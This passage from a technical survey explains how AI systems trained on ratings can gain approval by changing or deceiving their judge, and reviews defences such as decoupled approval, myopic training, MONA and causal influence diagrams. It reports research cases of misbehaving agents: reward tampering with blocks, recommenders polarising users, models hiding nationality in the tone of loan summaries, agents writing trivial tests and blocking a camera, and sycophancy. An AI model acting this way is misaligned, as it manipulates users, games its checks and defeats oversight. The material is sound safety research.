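| Adds 10 to any rating | Decoupled | 2 + 10p | 1 + 10p | Honesty |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of flattery | Coupled | 2 | 11 | Flattery |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of flattery | Decoupled | 2 | 1 + 10p | Flattery if p is above 0.1 |

In the last row, 10% is a tipping point. If the assistant flatters less often than that, training makes flattery rarer, which leaves fewer flattered users and increases honesty's lead. Above 10%, each round of training makes flattery more common and increases its lead. The result can therefore depend on the starting policy. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval may still avoid tampering when their assumption fails, as long as the problematic actions remain unlikely enough, and this example fits that suspicion.

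The 10% figure assumes that the effect of flattery wears off after one rating. If a single flattering answer changed the user permanently, flattery would soon be rated higher even if the assistant flattered only 5% of the time. After three answers, the probability that the user had received at least one flattering answer would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is above the 10% threshold.

An assistant that can recognise changed users would learn to flatter them even more easily. Those users always rate flattery 11 and honesty 2, so decoupled training would teach the assistant to flatter them, however rare they are. Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice, which shows that models can learn to make such distinctions in training.

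### Which changes in the judge cancel out

Uesato and colleagues use the term *self-aggrandizing actions* for actions that specifically raise their own ratings. They acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption and that the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

The proof covers changes that raise every rating equally, which leave the person's preferences as they were. It excludes changes in preferences almost by definition. Preferring one thing to another means rating it higher, so a change in preferences has to move some ratings relative to others.

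Carroll and colleagues give examples of both kinds. In one, the system's influence raised a person's ratings of both available actions by 20 points. Decoupled training would cancel that rise and correctly favour inaction, which the person preferred all along.

Bob's case is different, because the influence moves only his rating of conspiracy content, from −100 to +100, and leaves doing nothing at 0. Suppose that he rates each query after the system has acted on him, and that the system shows him the content with probability p. The average rating for showing it is then

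100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100.

This is above 0 whenever p is above one half. Decoupling makes the outcome depend on how often the system already shows the content, but it does not restore the ratings Bob would have given before he changed.

Uesato and colleagues introduce their paper with an example that contains the same mixture. A personal assistant might make its user more inclined to give high ratings, or might give the user simpler preferences that are easier to satisfy. Their proof covers the first case if the user becomes equally generous toward every action, but it doesn't cover the second.

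Real users probably change in both ways at once. Cheng and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic AI trusted it more. That trust might raise the ratings of all the AI's answers by similar amounts, in which case decoupling would remove much of the effect. But the users also became more convinced that they were in the right, which should raise the ratings of only the answers that agree with them.

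Developers who ask people to choose the better of two answers already get some of this protection. A good mood that raises someone's opinion of both answers equally doesn't affect the choice, but a new taste for flattery does.

### An experiment with movable blocks

Ordinary simulations are of little use for testing these algorithms, because nothing in the simulated world can alter the channel that carries the reward to the agent. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a three-dimensional simulated world without such a channel. The agent learns from a number represented by the distance between two blocks, so it can change its own feedback by pushing, carrying or throwing a block. Moving one block affects only the next reading, while moving the other affects every reading that follows.

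In the main task, the agent walks around a room and collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first. The researchers scored agents on the apples they actually collected, and counted an episode as tampering if the number stored in the blocks ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

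Uesato and colleagues used a neural network as the approver. They had trained it on a version of the task with secure rewards, and it rated each action by how much that action would help to collect apples. They did not train it to recognise or penalise tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
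| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agents trained on coupled approval mostly collected apples, but when their route took them past a block, they picked it up and moved it to raise their rating. The decoupled Q-learning agent walked past the blocks. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving them, so its 6% indicates how often a block gets knocked out of place by accident. The decoupled policy gradient agent had the same rate.

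Much of the improvement came from replacing rewards with coupled approval, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18% or 26%. This was largely because the approval agents trained only on the immediate rating, a short horizon that is separate from decoupling. Decoupling then reduced tampering by a further 12 to 14 percentage points.

The results are averages over two training runs per method. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for standard training, where they varied by 20 points across three runs. The reductions from decoupling are therefore larger than the observed variation, though two runs are few. The difference between 13.4 and 13.7 points is too small to mean much.

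In a second task, where the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, decoupling brought no visible benefit. The agent tampered in 68% of episodes under standard training and in 1% to 3% under every approval method, coupled or decoupled. The researchers think this is because they had trained the approver for this task to avoid tampering. Decoupling should matter most when the approver fails to recognise tampering. An automatic detector is not a dependable substitute, because an agent trained against it can learn to tamper in ways it misses.

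In all of these experiments, the agents tampered with blocks that stored a rating. The approver was a fixed network that would have given the same action the same rating before and after the tampering. This is like the coding assistant falsifying the log without changing the user's opinion.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the blocks can still stand in for a person. Changing the judge affects an agent's training in the same way as changing each rating after the judge gives it, as long as the agent receives the same numbers. A block that stays out of place would then represent a lasting change in someone's preferences.

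The argument is sound within its limits, but the blocks can imitate only some changes to the feedback. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a displaced block shifts the feedback by a constant amount and cannot permanently raise it for particular actions only. Uesato and colleagues note that the assumption behind the proof did not hold exactly in these experiments, so decoupling does tolerate some departure from it. But the blocks could not reproduce a lasting taste for flattery, which is the case where we would expect decoupling to fail, based on the flattery example.

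### What counts as the true rating

The proof compares the rating received to δ(s, k), the rating without tampering. When the judge is a person, someone has to define that untampered rating. The state s includes the person and their current preferences, so the simplest choice is to base δ(s, k) on what the person currently approves of.

With that choice, influenced Bob's +100 is true feedback and the tampering term is zero. The proof then applies and guarantees that training will follow Bob's current ratings. The system gains nothing by introducing natural Bob to conspiracy content, since he rates the proposal at −100. But if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, whether because the system accidentally influenced him or for some other reason, the system will learn to keep showing him the content.

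Kumar and colleagues make a different choice in their example of a personal assistant. They define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, and treat the difference between these and the user's reported preferences as corruption. This protects natural Bob's view, but only because the true reward is defined that way. The person building the model must still decide which changes in the user count as manipulation, since this can't be read from the ratings.

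The second choice, labelling Bob's new preferences as corruption, also takes the case outside the proof. The corruption is then 200 points for one action and 0 for the other, but the proof requires it to be the same for every query. The modeller therefore loses the guarantee by identifying the change as corruption. Without that label the guarantee holds, but it applies to Bob's changed preferences.

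### Rating what never happened

Decoupled approval also makes rating harder. A user can test a software repair the assistant has carried out by running the program, but has to imagine the result of a repair the assistant only might have made. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but their proof assumes that the supervisor gives accurate ratings that take long-term consequences into account. They suggest that AI systems could help the supervisor, for example by debating the merits of an action.

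When the judge cannot observe an action's result, the action's description matters more. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a system trained on approval of its plans still has an incentive to manipulate the source of that approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. Their method, also called MONA, combines a short training horizon with approval from an overseer who judges how useful each action will be later.

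The same problem affects decoupled approval when the query is a piece of text. A flattering query puts the reader in a good mood, just as a flattering answer would, and the reader then rates that query. The extra points depend on the query, so they do not cancel. In the chatbot case, decoupling therefore protects training from the effects of what the user read earlier, but not from the effects of the query they read to give the rating.

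### Later work

Farquhar and colleagues think decoupled approval has a similar aim to MONA but rests on stronger assumptions. They also tested a way of producing approval that they consider conceptually related to decoupled approval. In their experiment, a language model rewrites loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on each loan using only the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicts the correct decision in the artificial data, so a model can score higher by secretly encoding nationality in the rewritten text.

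To rate the rewriting step, the researchers had a frozen model (one no longer being trained) make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. This prevented the model in training from coordinating with its own later decisions. But the model in training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and the frozen model's decisions were influenced by the tone.

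The result does not contradict the proof for decoupled approval, because the frozen model was responding to the same text that received the rating, with no independent query. But it shows that a model in training can still influence a judge whose parameters are frozen, by finding an input that produces the required decision.

It is also unclear how well these methods work with an approver less reliable than the well-trained network in the apple experiments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this for MONA in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and then collect its reward twice. With exact approval, computed from a policy that behaves as intended, agents did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With approval that a model had learned from examples, the best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes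 the low figure to too little training, as the runs were very short. The learned approver therefore hasn't yet been tested against an agent skilled enough to exploit its mistakes.

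## Training that looks only a short way ahead

Training agents on the immediate rating alone produced much of the fall in tampering in the apple-collecting experiments. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps of reward that training takes into account, and training with a horizon of one step is *myopic*. Shortening the horizon is an attractive defence against induced approval because a developer can do it without knowing anything about how users change.

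### Why changing the judge takes time to pay

The case for myopic training assumes that the judge rates each action by the standards they held before it, and that training credits each action only for its own rating. Under the first assumption, an action that changes the judge can raise only later ratings. Under the second, the action gets no credit for those ratings. If both assumptions are true, training never makes an action more likely because of what it did to the judge.

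For Bob, conspiracy content pays only if training counts more than two steps. Showing it at every one of H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Over ten steps, that is 800 points more than doing nothing earns.

Developers often shorten the horizon gradually, using a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so distant rewards count for less. If Bob's dealings with the system never end, always showing him the content is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above one half. Values above 0.9 are common, so an ordinary discount would not protect Bob.

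Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons have this effect in a wider class of problems. Their theorem concerns a person with two cognitive states, natural (θ_N) and influenced (θ_I). The world is finite, every action has a predictable result, and the person cannot change back after being influenced. At each step the person gives a rating based on their current state, and the system maximises the sum of these ratings.

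Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average rating per step, over an endless run, when the system follows policy π from world state s and cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) · Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_t) as h → ∞,

where the sum runs over the first h steps. Now suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s_I, θ_I) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_N) > ε.

Here s_I is the state of the world just after the influence, s₀ is the starting state, and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, for a long enough horizon, the system has an *influence incentive*, meaning that every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would if the system did nothing.

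If the influenced person would give better ratings in the long run than the natural person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by influencing them. The system loses a limited number of points by influencing someone, but the gain of more than ε per step continues indefinitely, so even a small gain eventually exceeds the loss. If changing a user loses the system 100 points and the user then rates everything 1 point higher, the system recovers the loss after 100 ratings, or a little over three months at one rating a day.

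The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. It also does not imply that the influence is harmful. A tutor whose student comes to enjoy difficult books could satisfy the same inequality.

### A recommender that polarises its users first

The theorem describes optimal policies, which training might not find. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked for such a policy in a simulation. Their recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. It learns by Q-learning and cannot observe the user's tastes directly, only the clicks.

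A user's tastes consist of three click probabilities. The "strong left" user, for example, starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The recommender can change these tastes in only one way. Showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research into polarisation on social media.

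Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore loses 0.3 clicks on average, but it can raise the average clicks from each later left-wing article by up to 0.35. A myopic recommender with an accurate model of this user's tastes would never show the right-wing article, because of the initial loss.

The trained recommender did accept it. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the same with right-wing users, but with the two kinds of article swapped. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, mostly received what they already liked. The recommender used the same strategy on four kinds of user absent from its training, and it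 learned the strategy again when the researchers repeated the training.

The result is evidence that a standard algorithm can find and use a polarising effect when one exists, even if doing so adds few clicks. It is not evidence that real users react this way, because the researchers built the effect into the simulation. A simple comparison recommender, which chose sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one, got about as many clicks without a phase aimed at polarising users, but the Q-learning recommender kept converging on polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose plain Q-learning because it provably approaches the optimal policy, whereas the neural-network versions used in industry might learn a worse one.

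One proposal for real recommenders is to use separate models to represent the user, the creators of the content and society at large. Only the models for creators and society would plan ahead.

### What a short horizon hides

A shorter horizon restricts what a system can learn. If persuading someone takes N steps, training with a horizon below N never connects the first step to the result. A shorter horizon also leaves less time for the system to gain more from influence than it gave up to exert it, as Bob's case shows. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon can also encourage influence, by hiding the harm it does later.

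Their example is clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader scores a good article 2 and a clickbait article 3. After one clickbait article, the reader becomes cynical about the site and scores everything 1. A myopic recommender compares 3 with 2 and chooses clickbait. Over ten articles its total is 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, while a recommender that showed only good articles would get 10 × 2 = 20.

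A horizon of two steps is enough to correct this. Showing clickbait now earns 3 + 1 = 4, while showing a good article now and clickbait next earns 2 + 3 = 5, so the recommender shows the good article. If it replans after each article, it makes the same comparison every time and keeps postponing the clickbait. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

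The induced part of the later ratings is negative here, because the reader rates good articles 1 instead of 2. Myopic training ignores later ratings whether they rise or fall, so it removes both the reward for winning users over and the penalty for making them cynical.

No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Training with a long horizon rewards influence that raises later ratings, while a short horizon means the system isn't penalised for influence that lowers them. To choose a horizon, a developer would need to know which kind of influence is more likely in a particular product. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon alone is not guaranteed to remove all influence incentives.

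### When myopic training is not myopic

The second premise, that training credits each action with only its own rating, can also fail. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this can happen by accident. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict.

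Readers can become more predictable because their interests change, or because the unpredictable ones leave. Approval could rise for the second reason too, since average ratings go up when dissatisfied users give up on a product, even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing each remaining user with their own baseline would not reveal this.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve performance but the learning algorithm does not pick up on it. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which the agent can "cooperate" with its future self, which stands for changing users now in order to benefit later. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that never does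 averages −0.5. A truly myopic agent should still never cooperate, because cooperating always lowers its immediate reward, so an agent that cooperates fails the test.

Simple myopic learners nearly always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. Several copies of the agent learn side by side, and at regular intervals the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but in large populations the agents often came to cooperate. Population-based training selected copies that were doing well, and some were doing well because of their earlier actions.

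Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which should ignore the future entirely, settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so the reward for the previous step tends to arrive together with the next act of cooperation, and the algorithm credits the wrong action. A similar correlation disrupted Q-learning in Uesato and colleagues' toy problem for decoupled approval.

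The researchers tried *context swapping* as a remedy. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so whatever one learner invests benefits the next learner to arrive. In the simple tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service where reading about a topic increased a reader's interest in it and readers were more likely to return if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate there, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Some of this drift occurred even with ordinary myopic training because every recommendation affected its reader, so removing the reward for changing people does not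 stop a system from changing them as a side effect.

These were very small models, and chatbot developers may never use population-based training, but they do choose between versions. A company might train each version on immediate ratings alone, then keep whichever has the most satisfied users after a month. That choice is an outer loop with a one-month horizon, and it favours a version that has made its users easier to satisfy.

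### MONA: a far-sighted overseer for short-sighted training

Purely myopic training, which uses only immediate reward, gives an agent no reason to do the many useful tasks that earn nothing at first, such as writing tests before writing a program. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to address this by having an overseer look ahead on the agent's behalf.

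In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a forecast:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training maximises this sum one step at a time. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer before anyone sees how it turns out.

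Ordinary training would eventually reward the coding assistant for persuading its user that tests are a waste of time, because the user would then give more generous ratings. Under MONA, those later ratings don't affect the reward for the earlier remark. The remark goes unrewarded if the overseer sees no particular use in it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as manipulation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA prevents *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent uses at least two steps, which only work together, to get a high reward for behaviour its designers would reject. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback in each.

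The first setting comes closest to changing the judge, because the agent helps set the standard for its own later work. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes a program, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the program passes.

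After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training had learned to make its tests trivial. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept back. This held across ten training runs per method.

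The second setting is the loan task already described, in which the agent decides from its own summary of the application. The applicant's nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while their finances predict it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The agent with ordinary training averaged more, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, so it must have been passing the nationality through its summaries.

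A later revision of the paper reports that, in one experiment, the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, so that the agent earned a reward for doing so. The agent still hid the information in the tone of the summary. The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start, which made the hidden route easier to discover.

The third setting, which Heath later studied, is a grid world with a camera. The agent should push only one box into a hole, but it can push in two if it blocks the camera first. Heath reports that in the published runs with a neural network, the agent used this trick in 91.5% of episodes at the end of ordinary training and in none at the end of MONA training. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always used the trick, and the agent stopped using it, so MONA did more than keep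 the agent from discovering the trick.

The horizon in the grid world experiments ranged from one step to the full episode of 50, and longer horizons made the agent use the trick more often. With random errors added to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, although some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without the trick. How long a horizon is safe depends on how many steps the trick takes, which a developer usually won't know in advance.

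None of the three settings contains a person whose preferences change. The results support the general claim that myopic training prevents an agent from setting up its own later rewards, but they do not test it on a judge like Bob. Heath proposes testing it on recommenders that gradually shift their users' tastes, and expects the hard part to be finding an approval signal that reflects real value to the user.

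### The price of foresight that people can follow

MONA gives up plans that work for reasons the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have forecast a low value for it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Missing such moves in Go has no compensating benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, a baffling plan with a high reward might be brilliant or might exploit the judge, and the overseer often cannot tell which.

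The agent can still do better than its overseer. The researchers proved that if the forecasts correctly predict how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA agent earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. But they intended MONA for more capable systems and advised against using it for those of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

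They also prove that MONA finds the best policy when given perfect forecasts of the reward available under that policy. Suppose the overseer accurately forecasts Bob's ratings over ten steps. Showing him the content at once is worth −100 + 900 = 800. Doing nothing first is worth 0 + 700 = 700, because only nine steps remain in which to convert him. MONA would then teach the system to convert Bob immediately, which is the same problem ordinary training has.

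What the overseer forecasts therefore matters as much as the short horizon. Forecasting how useful an action will be, by the overseer's current standards, protects Bob, but forecasting how satisfied he will say he is does not. Asking users a month later whether some advice was helpful has the same problem, because the advice may have changed the people who answer.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the forecast. At the cautious end, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve whatever would help them. At the other end, they wait for the real outcome and pass the reward back, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. In between, overseers might consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed a hidden trick would forecast a high reward and have no reason to object to the trick. The researchers expect that overseers will often do best to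 predict how useful an action is without watching what the agent does next.

Heath began to test this range with learned approval, and the best agent trained this way never cheated but rarely did the task. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. The forecasts came from simple classifiers, so we don't yet know whether a better learned overseer would restore the agent's competence or bring the cheating back.

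### Influence that survives a short horizon

The first premise fails whenever a reply influences the person who then rates it, as a compliment can, whatever the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve this kind of sycophancy, and Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour developed in conversations of only one or two turns.

The developer's choice of what counts as a step determines how much an agent can do before someone rates it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in it. For a chatbot, a step might be one reply. If an agent works for a day and then gets a single rating that rewards everything it did, it has all day to influence the person who will give that rating.

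Because of its short horizon, myopic training gives a system no reason to convert natural Bob, but it does not undo a conversion. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, myopic training favours showing him the content, as does decoupled training on his current ratings.

This matters because developers retrain their models on new ratings, which can come from users the earlier model has changed. Suppose users slightly prefer flattery, rating a flattering answer 2.1 and a plain one 2. If months of flattery raise their rating of flattering answers by half a point, the next round of training uses ratings of 2.6 and 2. Now suppose the flattering answer also contains a mistake that lowers its rating by 0.4 points. It would have lost to the plain answer in the first round, 1.7 to 2, but it wins in the second, 2.2 to 2, even though neither round rewarded the model for changing users.

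Carroll and colleagues raise a related problem for systems that learn a person's preferences once and then act on them for a long time. Regularly updating the preferences may not solve this, because a person the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same. New ratings are independent of earlier versions of the system only if they come from people those versions did not affect, and such people become harder to find as more of the public uses the product.

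## Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to change the judge

Short horizons and decoupled ratings are both meant to stop a system from gaining reward by influencing the judge. To check before training whether a particular design still allows this, a developer can draw a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what affects what, and look for a path from the system's action through the judge to the reward.

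### Decisions, causes and rewards

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to represent a choice and its consequences. The diagrams have three kinds of node. A *decision node* represents something the agent chooses. A *utility node* represents a quantity the agent tries to maximize, such as a reward. A *chance node* represents anything else, such as the weather or a user's mood.

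An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node instead means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop, so an opinion that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

*Agent Incentives* (2021), the main paper on the method, uses a recommender as an example. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. Two chance nodes represent the user's opinions before and after seeing the posts. The original opinions affect the later ones, and so do the posts. Clicks depend on the posts and on the later opinions. The posts therefore affect clicks by two routes:

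posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The developers want the recommender to get reward through the upper route, by finding posts that suit the user, but it can also get reward through the lower route, by changing the user.

Arrows show only what can affect what. Behind each node except the decision there is a *structural function*, a rule that computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it, plus a random term for everything the diagram leaves out. If D is the choice of posts, O the influenced opinion and U the number of clicks, the functions are

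O = f_O(D, ε_O) and U = f_U(D, O, ε_U),

with the user's original opinion included in ε_O for brevity. The decision has no function of its own because the agent's policy supplies one. Once it does, the model gives the probability of every outcome. It also gives answers to questions about what would have happened otherwise: hold the random terms fixed, change one value, and recompute everything downstream.

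### When changing something pays

Suppose the agent acts as it normally would, but some variable W takes the value W_d that it would have had if the agent had chosen a different action, d. The resulting utility is U_{W_d}. The agent's real action still affects the utility by every route that avoids W, but the route through W carries the effect of d instead.

There is an *instrumental control incentive* on W if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a situation and an alternative action d for which

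E_π*[U_{W_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E_π*[U | what the agent knows].

The agent's best behaviour achieves its utility partly by affecting W. Control of W is "instrumental" because it is a means to utility.

For example, a recommender can show a user plain posts, which leave the user calm, or provocative posts, which make the user agitated. The table gives invented click counts for three users for each combination of post and opinion.

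| Posts | Opinion | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Calm | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Plain | Agitated | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Provocative | Calm | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Provocative | Agitated | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Only the top and bottom rows can really happen, because the posts determine the opinion. The middle rows are needed for the comparison.

Provocative posts get 9 clicks from Ana, while plain posts get 5. Agitation accounts for 5 of the 9, because provocative posts would have earned only 4 if they had left her calm. The recommender therefore has an incentive to agitate her, since without that effect it would do better with plain posts.

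Ben gives provocative posts 7 clicks and plain posts 5. Provocative posts would have earned the same 7 if he had stayed calm, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on his opinion, even though his opinion affects his clicks on plain posts. The recommender still agitates him as a side effect of showing him what he clicks on.

The definition is closely related to the split between genuine and induced approval. Let W be the judge's cognitive state and d the baseline, here plain posts. Then U_{W_d} is genuine approval, meaning the approval the same action would get from an unchanged judge, and the rest is induced. The induced part is 5 clicks for Ana and 0 for Ben.

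But the definition allows d to be any alternative, so it covers more than induced approval. Cara clicks most on plain posts, which leave her calm. If she had held the opinion that provocative posts produce, she would have clicked on the same plain posts 3 times instead of 8. So there is an instrumental control incentive on Cara's opinion, even though the recommender leaves that opinion unchanged. In the same sense, an assistant that avoids insulting its users has an incentive to control their mood. To test for induced approval, a developer has to fix d at the baseline.

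### A test that needs only the arrows

Developers rarely have numbers like those in the table. The main result of *Agent Incentives* is a test that does without them. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on W, meaning that some choice of structural functions would produce one, exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through W to a utility node:

D → … → W → … → U.

If no such path exists, either the decision cannot affect W or W cannot affect the utility. In the first case, W_d is the same as W, so the replacement changes nothing. In the second, the replacement changes W but not the utility. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal, whatever the numbers.

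If there is a path, one can choose functions for which the incentive exists. Let the agent choose 0 or 1, let each later node on the path copy the node before it, and let every other node be 0. The utility then equals the agent's choice, so the best choice is 1. If W is instead given the value it would have had under the choice 0, then W and every node after it on the path become 0, and the utility falls from 1 to 0.

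In the recommender's diagram, a path runs through the influenced opinions, so the recommender may have an incentive to control them. It has no incentive to control the original opinions, because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

The test is much more reliable when it finds no path than when it finds one. Ana and Ben have the same diagram, but only Ana's clicks give the recommender a reason to change her. A path also doesn't show how large an incentive is. The arrows would be the same if agitation added only one click in a thousand visits.

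### Wanting control and having it

An earlier version of the theory cast its net wider. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an *intervention incentive* on a variable X as a situation in which the agent could get more utility if it could also set X however it liked. With c standing for a way of setting X, the condition is

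max over π and c of E[U | π, c] > max over π of E[U | π].

The corresponding test is whether a directed path runs from X to a utility node once we delete the arrows that carry useless information to the decision. The test does not require a path from the decision to X, so variables the agent cannot influence can also pass it.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would always have such an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. Their main example is a lecturer who wants good test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. Student illness affects attendance and therefore the results, so the lecturer would like to control it, but the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. They therefore proposed a *control incentive*, which requires a path from the decision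 to the variable and a path from the variable to the utility. This became the instrumental control incentive.

The older notion is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. Everitt and Ortega's group pointed out that an agent might find a way to affect something the diagram shows it can't affect, as with the Super Mario bug. A developer deciding what to protect might want a list of everything the system would benefit from controlling. The judge's mood belongs on that list even if nobody can see how the system would affect it.

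Ben's case shows what the narrower notion misses. In his doctoral thesis, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, added the *impact incentive*, which covers side effects. There is one on W if every optimal policy π moves W more than a chosen distance c from its value under a baseline policy π′:

E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c,

where δ measures how far apart the two values are. The diagram admits an impact incentive if the decision has a path to W and a path to a utility node, which need not be the same path. Measured against a baseline of plain posts, the recommender has an impact incentive on Ana's opinion and on Ben's, but not on Cara's. Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive is a near relative, with doing nothing as the baseline.

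The difference matters for approval because a change to the reward can remove the instrumental control incentive without removing the impact. If the recommender stopped getting reward from Ben's agitation, it would lose nothing and would go on agitating him.

### The path that feedback needs

When a system trains on approval, the path to worry about is

action → judge → rating.

A person has to read an answer to rate it, and reading can change the person, so there is nearly always a path from the system's action through the judge to the rating. Removing either the arrow into the judge or the arrow out of the judge would remove the incentive to change the judge. But then either the judge would never learn what the system did, or the rating would no longer reflect anyone's opinion. In both cases, the rating would be the same on average for every action, and the system would learn nothing from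 it.

The recommender's diagram only seems to avoid this dilemma. Its arrow from posts to clicks is drawn as direct, but that route also passes through the user, who has to see a post before clicking on it. The diagram can separate a harmless route from a worrying one because it rests on an earlier decision about which effects on the user to draw as a change of opinion.

A developer can sometimes cut the path and keep the feedback. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that answers questions about the future, such as next week's price of a share. It earns reward for being right, so it may gain from a self-fulfilling answer. For example, a respected system that predicts a bankruptcy could scare off investors and cause one. The remedy, which they take from Stuart Armstrong, is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is 0 whatever happens.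 On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the true price and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system can therefore earn reward only when its answer cannot affect the world.

This works because the answer can be checked against the share price without anyone reading it. Approval can't be checked this way, because the judge has to read the answer to evaluate it, and reading it can influence the judge.

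Another approach is to split the judge into two nodes, one for what the judge believes about the action and one for the standards they apply to any action. Suppose the coding assistant deletes a test and explains that the test covered a feature the team removed last year. If the explanation is true, it makes the user's beliefs about the repair more accurate, which the developer wants to allow. If the assistant instead says that tests are mostly a waste of time, it influences the user's standards, which the developer wants to prevent.

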